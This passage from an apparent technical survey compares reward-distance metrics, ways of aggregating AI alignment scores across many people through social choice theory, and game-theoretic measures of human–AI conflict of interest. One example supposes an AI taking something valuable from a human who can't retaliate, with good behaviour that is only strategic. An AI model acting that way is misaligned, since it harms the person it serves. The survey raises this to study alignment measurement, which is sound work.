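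DARD has no regret guarantee. In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues point out that one of DARD's averages can still include impossible steps. They construct an environment where two reward functions rank all policies identically but have a positive DARD distance.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues designed STARC, a family of distances, around normalized regret. Each distance puts both reward functions into a standard form that removes shaping and S′-redistribution, divides each by a measure of its size, and takes the distance between the results. One standard form resembles EPIC's, but uses the expected return from s under some fixed policy instead of m(s), and averages over the states that the action can lead to. The measure of size can be the range of expected returns, which is range normalization applied to policies.

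Write J(π) for the human's expected return from policy π, and d for the distance. A distance is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, whenever the AI's reward function ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

[J(π₁) − J(π₂)] / [max J − min J] ≤ U · d

The left side is the human's normalized regret from moving from π₁ to π₂, so soundness guarantees that a small distance means a small loss. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies of this kind has a normalized regret of at least L · d. A large distance then always reflects a possible large loss. A further condition covers reward functions that rank all policies equally.

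Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Their regret guarantee covers any two policies, whereas EPIC's covers only the best ones, which training rarely finds. The guarantee also normalizes regret so that neither shaping nor a change of unit affects it.

EPIC is not sound in this sense, because ‖R‖₂ can be large even when the range of returns is small. Suppose the human's best and worst policies differ by 1 unit, the AI's choice leaves the human 0.9 units below the best, and ‖R‖₂ is 100. The loss is only 0.9% of ‖R‖₂ but 90% of the most the human could lose. EPIC is not complete either, since it can give a positive distance to reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can bound regret from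 below in all environments, because in some of them an agent's actions make no difference. STARC avoids this by measuring distance within one environment and treating reward functions that rank policies identically there as equivalent.

Any two sound and complete distances stay within constant factors of each other, so Skalse and colleagues don't expect anyone to improve on STARC substantially. The constants still matter in practice, because the definition requires only that some U exists for the environment, and nobody can convert a distance of 0.1 into a size of loss without calculating U. In the tests on random decision problems, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same normalization. Another choice of normalization and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

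Estimating the distance from samples can also weaken the guarantee. In a robot-arm task with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90, probably because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise doesn't cancel out. The estimate for the exact opposite of the reward function was 1.71. The estimates put all four test cases in the expected order, but nobody could have used the 0.90 to bound a loss.

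### SRRD and missing data

The available data often cover only a small fraction of the possible steps. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show that missing steps make EPIC's standard form inconsistent. They repeatedly shaped the same reward function at random in an environment with eight states, which should not have changed the standard form of any step. It stayed the same when the data included every step, but a step's standard form had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

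Their alternative, SRRD, adds four more averages to the standard form. They chose these so that shaping cancels even if different states lead to different sets of next states. As with EPIC and DARD, shaping and positive multipliers don't affect SRRD, and its last step is to compute the Pearson distance.

Nyanhongo and colleagues support SRRD with a theorem that bounds how much shaping remains, relative to the size of the rewards, when data are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the bound is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The order of these bounds doesn't show that SRRD leaves less shaping behind. In the worst case for each method, the proof allows the same amount of leftover shaping, 2M, and the bounds differ only because this amount is divided by 6Z, 3Z or 2Z, depending on how many terms remain in the formula.

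The experiments are more convincing. On a 20-by-20 grid, SRRD needed less data than EPIC or DARD to recognize shaped copies of the same reward function. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did barely better than a plain Pearson distance with no correction for shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues also used each distance to identify which agent a reward function came from. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. Its advantage disappeared when they added random noise up to five times the largest reward. They left STARC out of these comparisons because its standard form requires estimating a policy's returns, which can take almost as much computation as training a policy.

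SRRD's regret bound has the same form as EPIC's, with a constant of 32 instead of 16. Like EPIC's, it covers only the best policies and measures regret relative to ‖R‖₂, so it doesn't bound normalized regret.

| Distance | Changes it ignores | What it depends on | Policies its regret bound covers | What the bound compares regret with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, unit | Coverage distribution, including impossible steps | The best ones | ‖R‖₂ |
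| DARD | Shaping, unit | Coverage distribution and a model of the environment | No bound | – |
| STARC | Shaping, unit, S′-redistribution | The environment, or samples from it | Any two | Range of returns |
| SRRD | Shaping, unit | Sampled steps and what follows them | The best ones | ‖R‖₂ |

STARC has the right guarantee for measuring what the human would lose. SRRD is a reasonable substitute when data are sparse and estimating returns is impractical, but the evidence linking it to regret is mostly experimental.

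### When a misaligned assistant serves the human better

All of these measures assume that the AI makes the final choice, but often it only suggests a few options and the human picks one. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this setting, an assistant whose ranking differs from the human's can leave the human better off than one whose ranking matches.

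In their example, Alice chooses between three routes, and only the first is any good to her. On her own, she picks the right route 90% of the time, because 10% of the time she mistakes the second for the first. If an assistant shares her ranking and suggests the top two, she still picks the right route only 90% of the time. An assistant that ranks the third route above the second suggests the first and third instead. Alice never confuses those two, so she always picks the right one.

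The general result is that if two items in the assistant's ranking are swapped, so that the one the human likes less is above the one they like more, the human ends up with the better of the two less often and with every other item more often, because the shortlist tends to contain a weaker competitor. The swap helps the human if the two items are the ones they value least, and hurts if one of them is their favourite. When only the favourite has any value, the best assistant ranks it first and puts everything else in the reverse of the human's order. With ten options, Kendall's tau between that assistant's ranking and the human's is −0.6.

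That figure exaggerates the disagreement, since a human who values only the favourite is indifferent between the other nine. But the effect doesn't depend on indifference. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, four items are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 to the human, and an assistant that swaps the second and third serves the human better, even though the human prefers the second. This requires the human to be fairly accurate and some other item to be worth much more than the two swapped items. If the human is very noisy, or both swapped items are near the top, the swap usually does harm.

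Song and colleagues' test for when a swap helps uses the ratio between the values of two items. Here the ratio is 100/2 = 50, and about 32 is enough to pass. The ratio depends on where zero is on the human's scale, so subtracting 1 from every value raises it to 99 without changing the human's preferences. The test is a sufficient condition, so failing it on one scale doesn't show that the swap is harmful.

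An assistant that shared Alice's preferences exactly and knew about her mistake would also suggest the first and third routes. So when an assistant allows for the human's errors, the order of its recommendations is a poor guide to its preferences. To measure what the human loses, we should calculate regret from the option the human ends up with.

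## Scoring one AI against many people

A company that has scored an AI against each of a thousand users usually reports the average. Even if every score passes the rescaling test, averaging them assumes an answer to how much one user should give up for another's benefit. We can see this by working out which AI would get the best average.

### The AI with the best average

For Pearson correlation, write Uᵢ for person i's variance-normalized utilities and W for the AI's. The correlation between them is E(Uᵢ·W), so the average over n people is

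(1/n) Σ E(Uᵢ·W) = E(Ū·W), where Ū = (1/n) Σ Uᵢ

An AI's average correlation with a population equals its correlation with Ū, the mean of everyone's variance-normalized utilities, multiplied by σ(Ū). Since σ(Ū) is the same for every AI, ranking AIs by average correlation is the same as ranking them by their correlation with one imaginary person whose utilities are Ū. The average is highest when W, the AI's utility function scaled to variance 1, is a positive multiple of Ū, as it is for an AI that uses the sum of everyone's variance-normalized utilities as its utility function.

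σ(Ū) is also a ceiling on the average. If the members of a large population have an average correlation of 0.25 with one another, σ(Ū) is about 0.5, and no AI can average more than that. A low average may only mean that people disagree with each other.

For normalized regret, write Nᵢ for person i's range-normalized utilities. If the AI picks y from a menu M, the average regret is

(1/n) Σ [max Nᵢ over M] − (1/n) Σ Nᵢ(y)

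Only the part after the minus sign depends on the AI's choice, so the AI minimizes average regret by choosing the option with the largest sum of range-normalized utilities. Relative utilitarianism recommends the same option.

Averaging ranking scores across people also corresponds to a rule for combining their preferences. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of ranks, so the ranking with the highest average Spearman correlation orders outcomes by their average rank. This is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. The ranking with the highest average Kendall's tau has the fewest total pairwise disagreements with people's rankings.

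### Two averages with opposite verdicts

Two people, P and Q, have preferences over ten outcomes, including x and y.

| | x | y | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | Four at 1, four at 0 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.8 | One at 1, one at 0, six at 0.5 |

Both columns already run from 0 to 1. The range-normalized sum is 1.2 for x and 0.8 for y, so relative utilitarianism ranks x higher. The standard deviation is 0.5 for P's utilities and 0.26 for Q's. After variance normalization, P prefers x by 2 units and Q prefers y by 2.3, so y has the higher sum.

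Suppose AI X likes x best and y least, AI Y has the opposite preference, and both place the other eight outcomes halfway between. The table gives each AI's correlation with P and Q, and the regret of P and Q when that AI chooses between x and y.

| | Correlation with P | Correlation with Q | Average | P's regret | Q's regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI X | 0.45 | −0.51 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
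| AI Y | −0.45 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

On both correlation and regret, AI X suits P better and AI Y suits Q better. But AI Y has the better average correlation, and AI X has the better average regret. The averages rank the AIs differently because they weight P's and Q's interests differently. Average regret gives a tenth of Q's range the same weight as a tenth of P's, whereas average correlation gives it 1.9 times as much. P's and Q's choices don't show which weighting is right.

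Reporting the lowest score instead of the average doesn't avoid the problem, because finding the lowest score means comparing P's number with Q's.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can rank AIs for a population without comparing scores between people, but it may not identify a best-aligned AI. Each person ranks the AIs by how well each one matches them, and the majority decides between each pair. Suppose there are three assistants called Ash, Birch and Cedar. A third of users rank them in that order, a third rank them Birch, Cedar, Ash, and a third rank them Cedar, Ash, Birch. Two thirds of users are better matched by Ash than by Birch, two thirds by Birch than by Cedar, and two thirds by Cedar than by Ash. The vote produces a cycle, so no assistant counts as the best aligned.

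The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem isn't specific to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions, which for ranking AIs amount to these:

- Whatever rankings people have, the rule produces an overall ranking, possibly with ties.
- If everyone ranks one AI above another, so does the overall ranking. (This is the Pareto condition.)
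- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The overall order of two AIs depends only on how people rank those two. (This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

With three or more AIs and at least two people, no rule meets all of these conditions.

The proof considers a group that gets its way on Ash over Birch even when everyone else disagrees. Suppose its members rank Ash first, Birch second and Cedar third, while everyone else puts Birch first. The combined ranking then puts Ash above Birch. Everyone prefers Birch to Cedar, so by the Pareto condition it also puts Birch above Cedar, and therefore Ash above Cedar. We assumed nothing about how the others rank Ash against Cedar, so by independence the group always gets its way on Ash over Cedar too. Similar steps extend its power to every pair.

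Any group of two or more people that always gets its way can be split into two parts. In one possible case, the first part ranks Ash, Birch, Cedar; the second ranks Cedar, Ash, Birch; and everyone outside the group ranks Birch, Cedar, Ash. The whole group prefers Ash to Birch, so Ash goes above Birch in the combined ranking. If Ash also goes above Cedar, the first part has got its way, since everyone else prefers Cedar to Ash. Otherwise Cedar is level with Ash or higher, which puts it above Birch, and the second part has got its way, since everyone else prefers Birch to Cedar. Either way, a smaller group gets its way on one pair against everyone else, and so gets its way on every pair. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is a group that always gets its way. Repeatedly splitting it and keeping the part that always gets its way leaves one person, who is a dictator.

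Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that adding strength of preference doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result if each person's utilities have their own zero and unit. Under independence, the rule can still use only how each person orders each pair of outcomes, so Arrow's proof applies again. An agreement score that judges outcomes two at a time is limited to the same information. Baccelli discusses the two theorems side by side.

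Sen's result doesn't apply to correlations, because they are pure numbers with a fixed zero and unit. Averaging them does produce a consistent ranking of AIs, but it treats a 0.1 increase in P's correlation as offsetting a 0.1 decrease in Q's, which is a comparison between people.

A rule can also be designed for only some kinds of rankings. Suppose the assistants differ only in how cautious they are, and each user likes an assistant less the further it is from that user's preferred level of caution. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then never produces a cycle if the number of users is odd. Majority voting avoids interpersonal comparison, but real AIs differ in many ways at once.

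Neither theorem limits a score for one human and one AI, because such a score doesn't have to rank outcomes on behalf of both. If we use it to rank several AIs for one person, the result always follows that person's preferences. This makes them a dictator in Arrow's sense, which is harmless because nobody else's preferences are involved.

### Giving up independence

Relative utilitarianism and the Borda count satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except independence, and their rankings don't change when each person's utilities are rescaled separately. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave the best-known argument for relative utilitarianism in 1999 by weakening Arrow's conditions and proving that it is the only rule that meets the weaker set.

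*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of why someone might weaken independence. Two people have utilities of 1 and 0 for one option, 0 and 1 for another, and α each for a compromise. Under independence, the group must rank the three options the same way for every α between 0 and 1, because neither person's ranking changes. But it seems reasonable to rank the compromise last when α is 0.01 and first when α is 0.99.

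Dhillon and Mertens therefore applied independence only to redundant alternatives. An alternative is redundant if some gamble over the others is exactly as good for everybody. Preferences about redundant alternatives must not affect how the group ranks the rest.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, stay closer to Arrow. They point out that his framework contains two separate restrictions on what a rule may use. Independence, as they define it, means that preferences about anything off the menu can't affect the ranking of the options on it. Menu independence means that removing an option from the menu can't change the ranking of the others. They prove that no rule can satisfy both if it also treats people alike, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks gambles according to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

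Both restrictions are open to doubt. Peitler and Schlag question menu independence with an example from Sen, in which someone at dinner may decline the last apple in the basket but take one if there are two. They question independence with an example from the economist David Pearce, in which five kindergarten children face options x and y. Four of them prefer x because it gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness and would die under x but be cured under y. Anyone who knows only that four of the five children prefer x would choose x, but almost anyone who also knows what each child stands to gain or lose would choose y.

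Peitler and Schlag add four unavailable options to show the difference in stakes. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Suppose that one toy is worth 0.001 of the gap between dying and having 1,001 toys, and that the fifth child would also have 1,000 toys under y. If each child's utility is range-normalized over all six options, the children's utilities sum to 4 for x and 4.995 for y.

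Peitler and Schlag weaken each restriction with the idea of a comparable alternative. An alternative is comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble over that set. The gamble can be different for each person, so the alternative only has to lie between each person's worst and best options in the set. This leads to two theorems:

- Keep independence, but require menu independence only when the removed options are comparable to those that stay. The only rule left is the sum of utilities range-normalized over the menu.
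- Keep menu independence, but require independence only for preferences about comparable alternatives off the menu. The only rule left is the sum of utilities range-normalized over all possible alternatives, which Peitler and Schlag call the setting.

Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, and both fail if there are 2n or fewer.

The exchange rate between people's utilities comes from treating people alike after excluding any other information about their stakes, without measuring whose preferences are stronger. By a 1955 theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, a group ranking that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and respects unanimous preferences must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. To find the weights in the proof, we add one option for each person that is best for that person and worst for everyone else. People's positions among these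 options are symmetrical, so a rule that treats people alike must rank the options equally. Each option's total is the weight of the person who likes it, so all the weights are equal. The added options are comparable to the original ones, so we can remove them without changing the ranking.

The two rules can disagree, as they do in the kindergarten example. The rule based on the setting selects y. But x and y are the only options on the menu, so range-normalizing over the menu gives each child a 1 for the option they prefer and a 0 for the other. Option x then wins 4 to 1, which is the result the example was meant to discredit.

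The menu-based rule can also produce cyclic rankings. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* has an example we can apply to the three assistants. Suppose 40% of people value Ash, Birch and Cedar at 0, 1 and 2, 30% value them at 2, 0 and 1, and 30% at 1, 2 and 0. If we normalize separately for each pair, Birch beats Ash with 70% of the total, Cedar beats Birch with 70%, and Ash beats Cedar with 60%. If we normalize once over all three, Cedar has the highest average (0.55), followed by Birch (0.5) and Ash (0.45).

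Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-based rule for bargaining, where people shouldn't have to consider options that nobody would accept. They recommend the setting-based rule for policy, where governments make many yes-or-no decisions that ought to be consistent. Comparing AI systems for a population is more like policy, because developers release new models every few months and a model's rank shouldn't depend on which other models are in the comparison.

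Another example from Peitler and Schlag shows that the exchange rate can change which option is better. A firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Moving to the single price lowers the students' gain from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' gain from $61,250 to $80,000, so in dollars the single price is better by $11,250. If the two groups are the same size and each group's gain is divided by what it would gain at a price of zero, a dollar for students counts about six times as much as a dollar for adults, and separate prices are better.

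### Dominated options

In 1951, Arrow called relative utilitarianism "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding an option that everyone dislikes can change how it ranks the others. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) propose a measure without this defect. They normalize each person's utilities over the Pareto frontier, the set of options and gambles where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. An option's inefficiency is how far its average normalized utility falls below the best available average.

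Six axioms determine this measure up to a choice of unit, without using any comparison between people as data. They also fix the sizes of the numbers, which earlier arguments for relative utilitarianism did not. If U is the sum of n people's range-normalized utilities, then n − U and nⁿ − Uⁿ rank options in the same way, but an option can be twice as bad as another by one formula and not by the other. Reporting that one AI's average regret is double another's therefore requires an argument for the numbers as well as for the ranking.

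However, ignoring dominated options can discard the information that led to the right choice in the kindergarten example. Suppose we replace the four unavailable options with a single one in which all five children die. Everyone likes this option less than y, so it isn't on the Pareto frontier. Gonczarowski and Segev's measure then normalizes over x and y alone and chooses x by 4 to 1, while relative utilitarianism over all three options still chooses y. The measure would also ignore an AI catastrophe that everybody dreads, although including it could show how little other disagreements matter by comparison.

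### Whether relative utilitarianism avoids comparison

Dhillon and Mertens presented their theorem as a refutation of the idea that combining preferences requires interpersonal comparison. Baccelli accepts this if "comparison" means an assumption about shared levels or units of utility. But he argues that giving up independence makes comparisons possible again. Suppose x is above y by P's full range from worst to best outcome, while y is above x by only 0.6 of Q's range. A rule that uses only preferences between x and y can't take this difference into account, but one that also uses each person's best and worst outcomes can compare the fractions. Arrow himself wrote in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives might be useful because they make such comparisons possible.

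An agreement score can also compare such fractions, but relative utilitarianism uses them to decide that P's preference should prevail. This amounts to comparing people's units of utility, on a basis set by the rule rather than by measurement.

### Is one exchange rate fairer than another?

Sen doubted that the 0-to-1 scale was especially fair. He wrote in 1970 that other scales are just as symmetrical, such as one that gives everyone's worst outcome 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1. If he is right, there is no principled way to settle the disagreement over P and Q.

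Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree. Their paper is mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same for a group of people. They propose judging normalizations by a principle of equal say, which holds that each party should have the same influence over decisions. That principle rules out Sen's alternative. Suppose one person finds nine outcomes equally good and one terrible, while another finds nine equally bad and one wonderful. Their preferences are mirror images, but on Sen's scale the gap between best and worst counts nine times as much for the second person as for the first.

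Their case against range normalization involves Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. She has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian theory has a limited scale, from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The absolutist theory sorts nearly all acts into permissible and forbidden, so the difference between telling the truth and lying spans its whole range. Range normalization therefore treats the lie as being as bad on the absolutist theory as replacing ten billion happy lives with ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Under this method, Sophie should tell the truth even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

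Like the absolutist, P has every outcome at the top or bottom of the scale, while Q, like the utilitarian, has most outcomes in the middle and a few at the extremes. Range normalization gives P more influence over a typical choice, because two outcomes picked at random are, on average, much further apart for P than for Q.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord define equal say by starting from a party that is indifferent between all outcomes and so has no influence. Such a party has a constant utility function, and they measure any other party's say by how far its utility function is from the nearest constant one. The result depends on how we measure distance. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalizing it gives variance normalization. Equalizing the sum of the absolute gaps between the two functions equalizes the average distance from the median, and equalizing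 the largest gap gives range normalization.

They also argue from voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election. If we know nothing about the other parties' preferences and give one party slightly more weight, the chance that this reverses the choice between two options is proportional to that party's utility gap between them. Equalizing these chances across parties means equalizing their average gaps over all pairs of options. But a reversal also matters more to a party when its gap is large. Multiplying the chance by the gap gives a quantity proportional to the squared gap, whose average over all pairs is proportional to the variance of the party's utilities.

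| What the normalization equalizes | P's stake in x versus y, divided by Q's | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.67 | x |
| Variance | 0.87 | y |
| Average distance from the median | 0.53 | y |
| Average gap between pairs | 0.88 | y |

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer variance normalization because it follows from the most natural version of both arguments. They consider the objection that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, and they disagree about whether equal say shows how theories really compare. The objection doesn't apply to a population of people, so the argument for equal say is more persuasive here than in its original setting. It is still an argument about how much influence people should have, and someone with far more at stake might reasonably ask for more than an equal say.

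Variance normalization also depends heavily on the list. Armstrong objects in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that duplicates change the variance but not the range. With P and Q, listing Q's best and worst outcomes twice each is enough to change the verdict from y to x. To prevent this, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use a probability distribution over options, based on what the decision-maker would believe before seeing any evidence. This keeps the normalization from shifting as the decision-maker learns more, but a group of people would first have to agree on a distribution.

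Once utilities are normalized, people gain nothing by multiplying all of theirs by a million, but no normalization stops them from misreporting their preferences. Under range normalization, for example, Q could turn a defeat into a tie by claiming that x is the worst outcome and y the best.

### The Nash product

The mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. Let d be the disagreement point, which is what happens if people fail to agree. The rule chooses the option x with the highest value of

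[u₁(x) − u₁(d)] × [u₂(x) − u₂(d)] × …

among options that leave nobody worse off than d. It passes the rescaling test without any normalization. A constant added to someone's utilities cancels inside the brackets, and a multiplier scales the product by the same factor for every option. This doesn't remove the exchange rate between people. The product treats a small percentage rise in one person's gain over d as making up for an equal percentage fall in another's.

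The choice of d can determine which option wins. If disagreement would leave both P and Q at their worst outcomes, the product is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for x and 0 × 0.8 = 0 for y, so x wins. If disagreement would instead leave P as far below y as y is below x, the products become 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for x and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for y, so y wins.

In wage negotiations, the disagreement point is obvious because the worker and the employer can both walk away. Economists who want to use the product to judge whole societies have to find one. Gonczarowski and Segev note that Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura suggested a state among the worst imaginable for everyone, such as the death of all members of society. For an AI, d could be a world without the AI, or one where people keep the current model. Either choice would favour some people over others.

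The Nash product also conflicts with expected utility. Suppose one option gives two people gains of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Both products are 0, but a coin flip between the options gives each person an expected gain of 0.5, so its product is 0.25. A group that maximizes the product would strictly prefer the coin flip to either of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximizer can do. Peitler and Schlag consider this a reason to reject the product. Others consider the preference fair, because the coin flip gives both people a chance to gain.

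### Reward models trained on pooled choices

AI developers combine people's preferences whenever they train one reward model on many raters' choices. In 2023 the computer scientists Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that this amounts to using the Borda count. If the data compare every pair of answers equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores satisfy, for every answer x,

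Σ P(x over y) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(x) − s(y)]))

where the sums run over the other answers y, and P(x over y) is the share of all raters' choices that went to x. The left side is x's total win rate. The right side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the reward model ranks answers by how often they win.

Like other uses of the Borda count, this violates independence. Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order x, y, z, and two rank them y, z, x. x beats y by three to two, but y's win rates against the other two answers add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, while x's add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The reward model therefore scores y above x. Without z, which every rater ranks below y, x would score higher. So whoever picks the answers to compare also helps set the exchange rate between raters.

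Researchers use distortion to measure how much total utility people can lose because a rule sees only their rankings or choices. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) defines it as the largest ratio, across all possible cases, of the highest total utility that any option offers to the total that the rule delivers. These totals require a common unit. Without one, somebody's utilities could be a million times larger than everyone else's, and no rule that ignores this could guarantee anything. Researchers usually avoid the problem by normalizing utilities, which Aziz calls a "trick of the trade".

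In 2025 Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang applied distortion to AI training. They assumed that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same decisiveness β. When β is large, training on a pooled reward model can deliver as little as about 1/β of the best achievable average utility. Penalizing the AI for moving away from its original behaviour, as developers usually do, can make the loss grow exponentially with β, or even without limit, depending on which pairs raters see. Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use the Nash product, looks for a policy that raters prefer at least half the time to any other. It guarantees about 2/β of the best achievable average, and no method can guarantee more. But the shared β and the common 0-to-1 scale are interpersonal comparisons, so these ratios measure losses only if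 one accepts those comparisons.

Gonczarowski and Segev ask a similar question about allocating objects without money, using the exchange rate their axioms imply. If people take turns in random order picking their favourite remaining object, the average loss is at most 0.69 of a person's normalized range. No other method that uses only rankings and gives people no reason to lie can reduce the worst-case loss by more than 28%.

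Aziz also shows that bounds of this kind imply a guarantee that doesn't depend on whose gains count for more. If an option achieves at least half of the highest possible total of normalized utilities, no other option can give everyone at least twice as much utility and someone more than twice as much, because its total would exceed the highest possible. The guarantee still holds if anyone's unit changes, although "twice as much" requires a fixed zero, such as each person's worst outcome. But the guarantee is weak. In a choice between x and y, both options satisfy it, because each is better for one person and worse for the other.

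## Measuring conflict of interest when both parties act

An agreement score measures how similarly two parties value a list of outcomes, but not who can bring about those outcomes. This matters when the human and the AI both act. Game theorists describe such situations with a payoff table. In the one below, the human chooses the row and the AI chooses the column. Each cell lists the human's utility, then the AI's.

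| | AI plays left | AI plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Human plays top | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Human plays bottom | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, which is the prisoner's dilemma, the human gets more by playing bottom and the AI gets more by playing right, whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by playing top and left.

Swapping the "0, 5" and "5, 0" cells makes top the better row for the human whatever the AI does, and left the better column for the AI whatever the human does, so they end up with 3 each. Each party's utilities for the four outcomes are the same as before, so every agreement score also stays the same as long as the outcome weights don't change. With equal weights, the Pearson correlation is −0.69 in both games. A measure can distinguish the two games only if it uses information about what each party controls.

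### Turner's question

In a common-payoff game, both parties get the same utility in every cell, so their interests coincide. In a constant-sum game, the two utilities add up to the same number in every cell, so one party's gain is always the other's loss. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner asked how to place every other game on a scale between these two extremes. One of Turner's requirements was that the answer pass the rescaling test, meaning that it doesn't change under separate positive affine transformations of each player's payoffs.

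To meet this requirement, the two extremes, constant-sum and common-payoff games, can be restated in terms of the correlation between the parties' utilities. Doubling the AI's utilities in a constant-sum game changes neither party's preferences, but the sums are no longer constant. The correlation is still −1, and it likewise stays at 1 when a common-payoff game is rescaled.

One reply proposed using this correlation for every game. Turner had already considered this and had several objections. Correlation is symmetric, but one party may be more aligned with the other than the reverse. Suppose the human picks a number h and the AI picks a number a, each either 0 or 1. The human's utility is h + a and the AI's is a − h. Each party does best by picking 1, which helps the human when the AI does it but hurts the AI when the human does it. The correlation between their utilities across the four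 equally weighted outcomes is 0, which doesn't reflect this difference.

Correlation also ignores how the parties choose, so it counts outcomes they would never reach. Suppose the human can keep their savings or give them all to the AI. If the human keeps them, left gives both parties 2 and right gives both 1. If the human gives them away, left gives the human −10 and the AI 10, while right gives them −11 and 9. The correlation is −0.98, but the human will keep the savings, and then both parties want left.

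Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a definition that Turner provisionally accepted. Keep the human's strategy fixed, and write E for the human's expected utility given what the AI does. The AI's alignment with the human is

[E − lowest E the AI could have caused] / [highest E the AI could have caused − lowest E the AI could have caused]

In the game with h and a, the AI's alignment with the human is 1 and the human's alignment with the AI is 0. The formula passes the rescaling test for the same reason that normalized regret does. We need the AI's utilities only if we want to predict what it will do.

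Kosoy's score equals 1 minus the human's regret as a share of the range that the AI controls. This is narrow normalization, so the score can't measure how much is at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, the AI lowers the human's payoff by 4 when it plays right. In the swapped game, it lowers the human's payoff by 2 when it plays left. The score is 0 in both cases because the AI has only two actions and picks the one that is worse for the human.

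The score is undefined in some games if we predict the AI's action by assuming a Nash equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, for example, each party shows heads or tails, and the human wins if the coins match. At equilibrium both choose at random, so nothing the AI does affects the human's expected utility, and the formula gives 0/0. Kosoy suggested avoiding this by letting the AI choose after seeing the human's strategy.

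A commenter objected that the formula rates an action rather than an agent, whereas people want an aligned AI to act well in many situations. Another pointed out that good behaviour may be strategic. Suppose an AI can gain 2 by taking something worth 10 to the human, who can't retaliate. If the human becomes equally powerful, the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma, and some AIs might then cooperate. Their behaviour would look more aligned, although only the human's power has changed.

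### Axelrod's measure

In 1967 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a measure of conflict of interest for bargaining, where two parties either agree on something or get a fixed no-agreement outcome. The measure uses a graph with one party's utility on each axis. A rectangle extends from the no-agreement point to the point where both parties would get the best they could hope for. Conflict of interest is the share of this rectangle that no agreement can reach.

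Suppose two people divide 100 lottery tickets, each person's utility is the number of tickets they get, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. They can reach any point where the two numbers add up to no more than 100, which covers half of the 100 by 100 rectangle, so the conflict of interest is 0.5. If one of them may have at most 60 tickets, the rectangle measures 100 by 60. They can't reach a triangle with an area of 1,800, so the conflict of interest falls to 1,800/6,000 = 0.3.

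Axelrod supported the measure with axioms. It treats the parties alike, and small changes in utilities affect it only slightly. It also passes the rescaling test, because multiplying one party's utilities by k multiplies both the area of the rectangle and the area out of reach by k, and adding a constant only shifts both areas. We can therefore set each party's no-agreement utility to 0 and its best utility to 1, which turns the rectangle into a square of area 1. If the parties can agree on gambles, the measure never exceeds 0.5, because a coin flip between their favourite agreements gets them at least to the diagonal.

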